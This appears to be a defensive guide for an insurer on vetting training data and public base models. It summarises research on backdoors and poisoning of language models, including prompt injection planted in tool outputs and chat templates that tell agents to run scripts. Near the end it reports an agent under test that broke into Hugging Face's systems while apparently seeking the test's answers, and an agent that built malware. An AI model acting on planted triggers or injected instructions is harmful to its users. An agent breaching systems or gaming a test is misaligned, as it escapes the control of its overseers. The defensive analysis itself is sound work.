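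The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies with the task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a shop's order system. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 4,000 traces, which are recordings of what an agent saw and did, in this case while serving a shop's customers. The poisoned traces taught the model to send a customer's details to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned traces, worked about 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100.

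In a second test, the agents browsed the web and the training data contained 45,000 examples. The attack first had some effect with 225 poisoned examples, and with 454, or 1% of the data, it succeeded 99% of the time. In the shop test, 1% was only 40 traces and had no effect. A buyer who concluded from the shop test that 1% was safe would have been badly wrong about the web test.

Some backdoors need many more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in 161 runs to upload a user's passwords and keys whenever the system date was in 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when nearly half the training data was poisoned. The trigger may have been harder to learn because it was an ordinary date. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Boisvert and colleagues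 trained the whole model. Near the threshold, four runs on the same mix of data, differing only in their random seeds, had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

Attacks on pre-training can also require more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of which taught them to run an attacker's command. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, 2,500 poisoned documents made a 4-billion-parameter agent run the command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That was ten times as many documents as had reliably taught other models to produce gibberish. Poisoning 0.1% of the data, about 500,000 documents, raised the figure to 20%. The 1.4% and 20% figures each come from a single training run. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the figure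 with 0.1% of the data poisoned was 92.7%, averaged over three runs.

None of these thresholds is a safe limit for the insurer, because its task and model differ from those tested. The insurer can still cap how many examples any one outsider contributes. A limit of 40 records per contributor would have stopped a lone attacker in the shop test. It would not stop a group with several accounts, and the insurer could not apply it to its own claims handlers, who each write thousands of records.

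### Private data can contain an attacker's text

Hu and colleagues poisoned only the web text and kept all the later training data clean, on the grounds that such data "is usually privately curated and safe". That is a reasonable way to isolate one attack, but an organisation should not assume its own records are safe, because many more people may have written private data than can read it.

The insurer's claims records, for instance, might include 100 estimates a year from one repair garage, as many examples as the successful attack in the shop test needed. But the garage has less control than that attacker, because it writes the estimate while the insurer's staff write the summary that the model learns to produce. It could plant a trigger but would struggle to attach a behaviour to it. The insurer loses this protection if it trains the model to predict the whole record, including the text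 that outsiders wrote. It should therefore train the model to predict only the parts its staff wrote and use the rest as input.

Data that an AI agent collects is riskier. Companies often have a strong model, the teacher, carry out thousands of tasks, then fine-tune a cheaper model, the student, on the records, or traces, of that work. In *Malice in Agentland*, the attacker controlled a tool or web page that the teacher used, without directly touching the training data. In the shop test, a tool that seemed to log activity for compliance returned a hidden instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. Whenever the teacher obeyed, the theft became part of a trace, and the student learned it as a normal step.

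Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. The shop data included 200 poisoned traces out of 4,000, and the web data 1,242 poisoned examples out of 54,000. After fine-tuning, the student obeyed the planted instruction 100% of the time in the shop test, up from 17%, and 92% of the time in the web test, up from 41%. Some of this increase may have come from fine-tuning in general, which also made the student much better at its ordinary tasks. The attacker still had to show the student the same instruction at test time, so the training worsened an existing weakness rather than creating a wholly new one.

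The web traces had already passed two automated filters. One inferred the goal of each trace, and the other kept only traces that served that goal well. A trace can pass both and still leak data. Four models designed to detect harmful content did little better. The best caught 69% of the poisoned web examples, leaving about 370, which is more than the 225 that were enough to have some effect in the earlier web test. If the insurer's assistant looks up car parts on garage websites, the insurer should not train on those sessions automatically. It could collect data only from approved sites, or replace outside tools with copies it controls.

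User feedback raises a similar problem. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then train it to give the answers people prefer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned such ratings so that a trigger phrase would make the model comply with harmful requests. If the insurer trains its assistant on customer ratings, any policyholder can influence the next version. Ratings from staff are safer, and the insurer can also limit how many ratings from one account enter the training data.

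### The Mercor breach

A well-known supplier can also lose control of its systems. Mercor, an American startup valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026, attackers put hostile code into LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside experts were investigating.

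Lapsus$, an extortion group, said it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It also posted samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims. According to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, the company had not yet confirmed that any data had left its systems.

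Mercor's customers acted before they had confirmation. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes what it calls the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*.

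These reports describe theft rather than poisoning, but an intruder who can copy a training set may also be able to edit it. A customer that had stored hashes of its data before the break-in could check for changes in minutes. Without hashes, it would have to rely on Mercor's logs. Hashes don't prevent theft, so the insurer should also send a labelling company as little data as possible, and remove policyholders' names and addresses first.

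### Questions for a data supplier

The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends that everyone who develops, uses or secures AI should "Know Your Supplier". For the insurer, that means asking questions whose answers could rule a supplier out.

| Question | Answers that count as failure |
|---|---|
| Who wrote and labelled the examples, including any subcontractors? | "Vetted experts", with no record of who produced which example |
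| How many examples can one person or account contribute? | The supplier doesn't know, or offers only a percentage of bad data |
| Do we receive the files themselves or a list of web addresses? | Addresses without a hash of the content at each one |
| What do your hashes cover, and how do we get the key to check your signature? | Unsigned hashes on the download page, or hashes of captions or file names only |
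| Did AI agents collect any of the data, and which sites and tools did they use? | "Any site they needed", or a filter's approval as the only safeguard |
| How did you check the content, and how many deliberately planted bad examples did that check catch? | A scan with no measured detection rate |
| If intruders reached your systems, how would you show that our data had not changed? | "We have seen no evidence of tampering", with no earlier hashes or access logs |
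| How soon would you tell us about a bad batch, and could you identify every record in it? | No deadline in the contract, or no batch records |

A bad answer doesn't prove that the data is poisoned, and a small insurer may not be able to make a large vendor answer. The most serious failure is having no record of who produced each example, because the insurer then couldn't remove one contributor's work after an incident. It should reject data without these records for any model that influences payouts. Instead of buying 10,000 such summaries, it could buy 2,000 from a vendor that keeps proper records, or pay its own claims handlers to write them.

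Public datasets usually have no sales team to ask, so the insurer has to look for the answers in the documentation. If nobody has published hashes, the insurer can compute its own on the day of the download, so that it can at least detect any later change to its copy.

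## Profiling a dataset before training on it

Profiling a dataset means measuring its contents before training a model on it: how many records there are, which fields are empty, how often each label occurs and which records look unlike the rest. Unlike hashes and signatures, profiling helps the insurer check whether the data is fit to use. It is good at catching accidental errors but much worse at catching records that somebody planted and made to look ordinary.

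### The procedure

The steps below go from least to most effort, and the early ones catch errors that would invalidate the later ones. For example, counting the labels is a waste of time if a faulty export has shifted every field by one column.

| Step | What the insurer does | Fault it can reveal | A bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarantine | Keeps the files on an isolated machine and opens them as plain text | Hostile code | The dataset will only load with a program that came with it |
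| 2. Format and schema | Checks every record against a schema, the list of expected fields and permitted values | Broken exports, hidden text | Payouts in the date column, or invisible characters in 80 summaries |
| 3. Counts and missing values | Counts records and empty fields by source and month | Lost or cut-off data | The vendor promised 10,000 claims, but 9,412 arrived and none is from March |
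| 4. Duplicates | Compares record hashes for exact copies and shared phrases for near-copies | Repetition, test records that are also in the training data | One summary appears 400 times |
| 5. Label distribution | Compares the share of each category overall, by region and by contributor | Skewed sampling, careless labelling | One contractor marks 35% of claims as fraud, while the others mark about 4% |
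| 6. Comparison with an earlier trusted version | Lists every record that someone has added, removed or changed | Tampering, accidental edits | 300 old claims have new summaries and nobody logged the edits |
| 7. Outliers in embedding space | Finds records that lie far from all others | Corrupt or off-topic text, crude poison | Sixty recipes among the claims |
| 8. Human review | Has claims handlers read a random sample as well as the flagged records | Mistakes that take judgement to spot | Fluent summaries that give the wrong amount |

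NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* covers several of these steps in general terms. It also warns organisations not to introduce bias while cleaning the data. If the insurer deleted every claim without an email address, it would probably remove more of its older customers' claims than its younger customers'.

An embedding, which step 7 relies on, is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so if the numbers are treated as coordinates, windscreen claims are close together and flood claims are elsewhere. An outlier is a record with no close neighbours. It may be genuine, such as a claim for a car damaged by a horse, so a person should look at outliers before anyone deletes them.

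Step 6 is the strongest check against tampering because nobody has to recognise a bad record. Any unexplained change is enough to start an investigation. But the check only works if the earlier version was sound, and it can't help with data the insurer has just bought for the first time.

For step 8, the insurer has to decide how many records to read. Suppose 100 of its 20,000 records are poisoned, or 0.5%. The chance that a random sample of n records contains none of them is about 0.995ⁿ. A sample of 200 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. At two minutes per record, reading 600 would take 20 hours. The reader also has to recognise a poisoned record, and a well-made one shows few signs of tampering.

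### Errors, bias and unwanted content

The best evidence for profiling concerns ordinary mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They had models predict labels for examples the models had not seen in training, and flagged those where the prediction clashed most strongly with the given label. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each one in a random sample where there were too many. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

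By this measure, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of quick sketches. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the method did not flag. If the insurer's records had the same average rate, about 660 of the 20,000 would have a wrong label.

On average, only 51% of the flags were right, but they still saved the workers a lot of checking. In a set of 25,000 film reviews, the workers checked 1,310 flagged reviews and confirmed 725 errors. If those were the only errors in the set, 1,310 reviews picked at random would have contained about 38. The method needs fixed categories, so the insurer could use it on a classifier's training data but not directly on written summaries.

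The insurer should check its test records this way first, because it will use them to choose between models. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced more of the systematic labelling errors, which made them look more accurate than they were. Correcting the labels in the image benchmark ImageNet did not change how the models ranked, but if the share of mislabelled images had been 6% higher, a smaller model would have beaten a larger one on the corrected labels.

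Software can also find personal data. When Boisvert and colleagues screened their shop data for poison, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a classifier from OpenAI, flagged 51.8% of the clean records because they contained addresses and card details, as shop records normally do. That made the classifier useless for finding poison in this data, but it might help someone who wants a list of records to anonymise.

Investigators check a dataset for illegal images by comparing the hashes of its images with lists of hashes of known material. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse among those that LAION-5B links to. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline and released a cleaned version the following year. This method cannot detect images that are not on the lists, so a dataset with no matches may still contain illegal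 images.

Bias is harder to find automatically because somebody has to choose which groups to compare. The insurer would notice that one region has far more rejected claims than another only if it counted rejections by region. Even then, it could not tell from the counts whether the region has more fraud or stricter claims handlers.

### Safety classifiers and planted records

Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety classifiers over the training data for the web and shop agents described earlier. The table gives the results for records that an attacker planted directly. The first figure is the true positive rate, the share of poisoned records the classifier caught. The second is the false positive rate, the share of clean records it wrongly flagged.

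| Classifier | Web data: caught / wrongly flagged | Shop data: caught / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% |

If AprielGuard did as well on the insurer's 20,000 records as it did on the shop data, and 100 of them were poisoned, the result would be:

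poisoned records found: 0.043 × 100 ≈ 4

false alarms: 0.063 × 19,900 ≈ 1,250

At three minutes per record flagged by the classifier, staff would spend more than 60 hours finding four poisoned records, and 96 would remain. About one flagged record in 290 would be poisoned, compared with one in 200 in the whole dataset, so staff would do slightly better by picking records at random.

False alarms are a problem for any screen when poisoned records are rare, but a good screen can still be worth running. In a dataset with 100 poisoned records and about 20,000 clean ones, a hypothetical screen that caught 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would find 90, miss 10 and raise about 200 false alarms. Reading the flagged records would take less than two days.

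Developers built these classifiers to spot harmful content and unsafe behaviour in a model's conversations, but a training record that teaches an agent to call a web address may contain nothing that looks harmful. AprielGuard did far better on the web data that the attackers had poisoned through the environment, where it caught the 69% of bad records mentioned earlier and raised no false alarms. Those records contained the attacker's written instructions, which are probably easier to recognise. On the equivalent shop data, though, it caught only 9.7%.

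Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard flagged none of the records that contained written instructions. Boisvert and colleagues think the instructions manipulated the classifiers themselves. An insurer that uses a language model to review its data should therefore give the model no tools and no access to other systems, because some of the records may be written to control it.

### Methods designed to find poison

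Simple checks can catch crude poison. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tried two of them on a dataset whose poisoned records contained an invented trigger word. One compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and the other asked a language model to judge the records. Both caught every poisoned record. The word-frequency check flagged no clean records in that dataset but wrongly flagged 3.6% of a separate clean dataset. The language model wrongly flagged 6% of the clean records in the first dataset and 7.8% of the second.

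The researchers then tried both checks on subtler data of their own, which gave models a hidden bias towards a particular politician, country or religion. Neither check caught more than 6% of the records. Telling the judge exactly how the attack worked and what it favoured made little difference.

Other methods use embeddings or the model's internal activations for each record. Spectral methods find the direction in which these values vary most and remove the records at its far end. Clustering methods sort records into groups and treat a small, separate group as suspicious. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), common filters of this kind assume that poisoned records lie far from clean ones, and stronger attacks can easily break that assumption.

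Draganov and colleagues also tested four methods of this kind on their own attack. After filtering, the attack still worked 30% to 82% of the time, depending on the method and on whom the model was meant to favour. When they instead removed a random tenth of the data, it worked 36% to 78% of the time. The test was hard because every record in those datasets was poisoned, which left no clean majority to compare against. But even a classifier they trained on examples of the actual poison stopped only one of the four attacks.

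How well this attack worked depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, unlike the backdoors that need a roughly fixed number of poisoned records. It worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. The insurer would therefore be much more exposed if one supplier provided most of its training data than if 100 poisoned records turned up among 20,000.

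*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three ordinary text-outlier detectors and a language-model judge on crowdsourced fine-tuning data, and most set-ups found no poisoned examples. The best one missed most of them and scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flags that are correct. The poisoned examples were hard to detect because they were ordinary, relevant text.

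A different approach uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training record changes the model's error on a trusted example. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this approach to models that write summaries, where a poisoned record might pair a positive document with a negative summary. The defender first has to fine-tune a model on the suspect data, and also needs 1,000 clean documents for comparison. A second filter then examines the meaning of the 20% of records with the most influence, which would be 4,000 records for the insurer.

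Influence estimates are not always reliable. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used standard influence functions to look for the training text that made a small language model produce toxic language. Removing the text they identified, up to 10% of the training data, cut toxicity by at most 10%. The experiment concerned toxic text, not backdoors, but the result is a reason to test the method on known bad records before relying on it.

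*GradSentry* (2026) is a method for finding poisoned records using gradients, the changes to the weights that each record would cause in training. It flags records whose gradients spread unusually evenly over many directions, as those of poisoned records did in tests of several kinds of attack and different amounts of poison. The tests covered only fine-tuning on example answers. One pass over the insurer's 20 million tokens should take roughly 40 minutes of GPU time at the speed assumed earlier, though handling records one at a time would slow it down. The method needs the data itself, so it can't help the insurer check a model that somebody else has already trained.

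An insurer with a machine-learning engineer could reasonably try an influence or gradient method on purchased data. An insurer without one would do better to spend the time comparing versions of the dataset, counting records by contributor and reading individual records.

### Why no filter can catch everything

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that detecting backdoors requires assumptions about the clean data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". Models trained on these pictures became more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. But a genuine collection of photographs might also contain many cats in hats. In ImageNet, tennis balls already work as a trigger, although nobody tampered with the pictures.

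The insurer could face the same problem. Suppose every claim that mentions a certain garage ends in a quick payout. The garage may be honest and careful, or somebody may have planted the pattern, and the records could be identical either way. To find out which, the insurer would have to look beyond the dataset, perhaps by inspecting a few repaired cars.

Every detector therefore misses poison that doesn't fit its assumptions. A detector designed to find poisoned records that form a separate group misses those that blend in. One designed for small, faint triggers misses a conspicuous one such as a hat, and one designed to find records that harm accuracy misses poisoned records with correct labels. Khaddaj and colleagues built their own detector on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one whose examples change the model most. They reason that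 if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger. Their detector worked on a range of standard attacks on image classifiers, but measuring a feature's strength directly takes a lot of computation. For one illustration, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a dataset of small images.

Attackers can also design poison to evade a known filter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks that evaded several common anomaly filters, which had stopped older attacks not designed to evade them. With 3% poisoned data, a spam filter's error rate rose from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%. The experiments used simple linear models and assumed an attacker who knew a great deal about the data and the defence. An insurer testing the model would also probably notice such a large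 fall in accuracy, whereas a backdoor would not cause one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these filters rely on bad records differing from good ones in some way that the defender can measure. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on this. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, so a person profiling the data would have seen only numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists often named the same animal as its favourite. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect and tests it further.

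The effect also occurs with ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased text, and strict checks removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted it.

How much this matters to the insurer depends on how it trains. Nief and colleagues found that the effect in open-weight models depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training with its default system prompt, it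 mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt. With ChatGPT's prompt or an empty one, the figure was at most about 20%. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a single small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that the content of the data does not matter. But the theorem does not guarantee that a trait will become strong enough to notice, so it is compatible with the fragile results of Nief and colleagues.

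Egan and colleagues propose looking for the trait in the weights. The defender has the suspect teacher write several datasets on different tasks, fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each, and records how the weights change. The skills that the copies learn vary from task to task, while a hidden trait should appear in all of them to a similar degree. The method estimates the direction of the trait as

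û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes differ between tasks. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions that vary a lot and keeps the consistent ones. The defender then exaggerates the direction û in a model and watches what it starts to talk about.

In tests on seven tasks, this method recovered the hidden animal preferences without prior knowledge of them, and removing the direction it found suppressed the preferences with almost no loss of skill. But the formula always returns a direction, even if there is no trait. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher model, and a vendor's file of claim summaries is only one dataset.

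The evidence for the original effect comes mostly from cases where the teacher and student are the same model, so using a base model from a different family should help against it. This did not stop the hidden preferences planted by Draganov and colleagues, which passed from Google's Gemma to models from OpenAI, Meta and others. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed more generally that training data can pass an automated monitor and still make a small research model misaligned.

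If a model wrote any of the data, the insurer should ask which one and, if it can get access, test that model for unwanted behaviour. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that both steps may still work where filtering the text does not.

### When to accept a dataset

The insurer should write down its acceptance criteria before anyone opens the files. Otherwise staff may be tempted to adjust the limits to suit a dataset they have already paid for. NCSC New Zealand asks for "a base level of security" before data leaves quarantine, but lets organisations decide what that is. The limits below are a reasonable starting point for the claims assistant, but a model that decides payouts needs stricter ones.

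| Check | Accept if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Every promised record arrived and all hashes match | Return the files |
| Schema | At least 99.9% of records pass and none contains unexplained hidden text | Ask for a new export, and reject the data if the supplier can't explain the fault |
| Duplicates | No test record is also in the training data, and near-copies make up less than 1% | Remove the copies and find out who supplied them |
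| Distribution | Each category's share is within three percentage points of the expected figure, overall and for each large contributor | Wait for an explanation that someone can check |
| Changes | A named person approved every change since the trusted version | Restore the earlier version |
| Content | There is no illegal material and no personal data that the task does not need | Restrict access and get legal advice about illegal material; remove the personal data |
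| Human sample | Readers find no more than 12 ordinary mistakes in 600 random records, and no sign of planting | Correct the labels; if there are signs of planting, reject everything from that contributor |
| Seeded test | The screens catch at least 80% of the test records and wrongly flag no more than 2% of clean ones | Don't count the screens as a safeguard |

For the seeded test, an employee who does not run the screens writes 50 harmless imitations of poisoned records, some crude and some subtle, and adds them to a copy of the dataset. The team screens the copy, counts how many of the imitations were caught, and then deletes the copy. This measures how well the screens work on the insurer's own kind of text, where a vendor's published detection rate may not apply, but only against the kinds of poison the employee thought of.

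If the vendor's summaries fail, the insurer can leave them out and train on its own 20,000 records. If they pass, the insurer should still keep them labelled by contributor and limit their share of the training data, because a few dozen well-made poisoned records could meet every criterion in the table.

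## Selecting and loading a public base model

A public model comes as a folder of files: the weights, a configuration file, a chat template and sometimes the developer's own programs for running it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malicious code in the folder can run as soon as someone loads the model. Fine-tuning may weaken behaviour the model has learned, but it can't undo the effects of code that has already run. If that code copies the password to the insurer's claims database, the attacker has the password before training begins.

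The insurer should therefore take these steps first, in this order:

1. Find the publisher's account through the publisher's own website, and download only from that account.
2. Write down the exact revision of the model and always request that one.
3. Compare the hash of every file with the publisher's, and verify the signature if there is one.
4. Choose a file format that can hold only weights.
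5. Refuse any programs in the folder unless an engineer has read them.
6. Read the chat template.
7. Load the model for the first time on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys.

Nothing in the folder runs until step 7, so a mistake in an earlier step does no damage if somebody notices it in time.

### Publisher, revision and signature

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and upload a model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single Meta model there in July 2025. If the insurer uses Meta's own release, it doesn't have to decide whether to trust the publishers of those versions.

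Fake accounts can be convincing. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of a genuine OpenAI model. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to its real documentation, but added an instruction to run a program in the model's folder. On Windows, this program installed software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the likes came from accounts with names in one of two auto-generated patterns. Following a link from OpenAI's own website, rather than relying on popularity figures, would have led users to the right account.

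The attackers had also given the malicious function a name that suggested it verified checksums. The insurer should compute hashes with its own tools, never with a script from the folder it is checking.

Step 2 matters because a publisher can change a model after people have reviewed it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes an attacker called Mir2k who uploaded two models, each with a Windows program hidden in its file. Days later, on 26 November 2026, Mir2k rewrote the chat templates so that the models would prompt users to run a command that started the program. A user who had pinned the earlier revision would not have received the new template, but their file would still have contained the hidden program.

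A signature shows who approved the files. Since April 2025, developers have been able to sign a whole model with a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The tool produces a signed manifest, like the one a careful data vendor supplies. The insurer has to check whose signature it is, because Mir2k could have put a valid signature on the hostile models. If a developer does not sign its models, the insurer can look for hashes on the developer's own website, and should at least record the hashes of what it downloaded.

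### File formats and bundled code

Python programmers have traditionally saved models in the pickle format, which stores data together with instructions for rebuilding it. The computer follows these instructions when it loads the file, including any that an attacker has added. The newer safetensors format stores only arrays of numbers. Its loader rejects any file whose declared contents do not fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot hide a program at the end. GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, is less strict. It stores the chat template alongside the weights, and the programs that read it ignore anything after the last weight.

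| Part of the folder | What an attacker can put there | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in pickle format | Instructions that run on loading | Choose another format, or use PyTorch 2.6 or later and leave its weights-only setting on |
| Weights in safetensors format | A backdoor, but nothing the loader will run | Prefer this format |
| Weights in GGUF format | A backdoor, a hostile template or a hidden program | Make its own GGUF file from the publisher's safetensors file, or check for extra bytes |
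| Configuration file and bundled Python files | Code that runs before the weights load | Leave the loader's "trust remote code" option off |
| Chat template | Instructions that users never see | Compare it with the original developer's version |

Mir2k relied on GGUF's tolerance of extra bytes. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss the program. In the other, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. Düzgün published a free tool that finds extra bytes and rebuilds the file without them, leaving the weights unchanged.

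In the same month, the software security company JFrog found models that carried hostile loading code, as ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts. A new account published what looked like a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2, with a configuration file that pointed the loading software to the attacker's Python files. Anyone who loaded the model with "trust remote code" switched on would have run those files before any weights loaded. The files collected passwords and access tokens from the machine. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to escape the restricted environment in which templates normally run.

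Ordinary precautions would have stopped all three routes. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has blocked the pickle files by default, and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs templates in a sandbox that blocks the escape. But some servers process templates without a sandbox, so the insurer should check whether its own servers use one.

An AI agent had built this malware. Fourteen seconds after uploading the model, the agent tested it on its own machine, which published the agent's own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model that contained only code and no weights. A scanner for pickle files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim. The insurer should not treat the absence of a warning on Hugging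 Face as approval of a model.

Refusing bundled code also depends on the loading software working as intended. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that could let malicious models run code. Rankiteo, which scores security incidents, describes a critical weakness in Transformers, probably the same flaw, that an attacker could exploit with a malicious configuration file. The insurer should install the latest Transformers security fixes before it loads a model from anyone new.

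### The chat template and the first load

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It marks where each person's message begins and can add its own instructions. It processes every prompt, and users usually don't see the result.

The attacks Düzgün found used this ordinary ability to add text. In one group of models, a phrase in the user's message made the template insert a fake instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. If the insurer's assistant could run commands on a company computer, it might download and run the script. Models in safetensors format have templates too, usually in a separate file, so choosing that format does not remove this risk.

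Fine-tuning does not remove it either, because training changes the weights but not the template. A test of the weights would also find nothing wrong, since the weights themselves may be sound. Comparing the template with the original developer's takes minutes. If the two differ, an engineer should read every line that differs or use the original.

For the first load, one computer can download the files and another, with no network connection, can open them. The malware that JFrog found sent stolen passwords to Hugging Face, so blocking only unfamiliar websites would not have stopped it. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

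A model that shows no suspicious behaviour when first loaded may still be unsafe. The password stealer that HiddenLayer analysed checked for signs of a virtual machine, which security staff often use for such tests. The main benefit of loading a model in isolation is that it leaves nothing valuable for hostile code to steal.

### Counting malicious models

Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. The site had recorded 2,428 downloads of them by the next day.

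One person or automated system may account for many of these downloads. Some of them probably came before Mir2k changed the templates, and even after that, the program started only if a user ran the command. The download count therefore doesn't support the word "victims" in Düzgün's title.

Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the insurer should not treat this as its chance of downloading a hostile model. The total includes many repositories without any GGUF file, while the five are only the malicious GGUF models that the scan detected. The scan could not count private repositories, models on other sites, backdoors in the weights or models that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the ones JFrog had found two days earlier.

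### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Even if the publisher is trustworthy, the insurer also depends on the hub that stores the files. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had been testing the agent's hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes the agent was looking for the test's solutions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a server that processed datasets automatically. Hugging Face had in effect not applied step 5 to its own machines.

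Hugging Face found no evidence that the OpenAI agent had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site), and it verified that its published software packages were clean. A later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), identified five customer datasets the agent had accessed, all apparently connected with the test.

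The agent could have done more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that it obtained write permissions in Hugging Face's source control, where the company keeps its code, and read a store of 136 keys. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, adds that the agent proposed a code change to probe the company's automated build system. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its published software.

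That finding is reassuring, but it depends on the logs and systems the company could examine. A customer that had recorded its model's hashes before the agent entered on 11 July could download the same revision again and compare hashes. A customer that first downloaded the model after the agent entered would need the developer's signature, or a hash the developer had published outside the hub. A hub is convenient for downloading files, but the insurer should base its trust on the developer's signature rather than the hub's security.

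### Recovering a trigger from the weights

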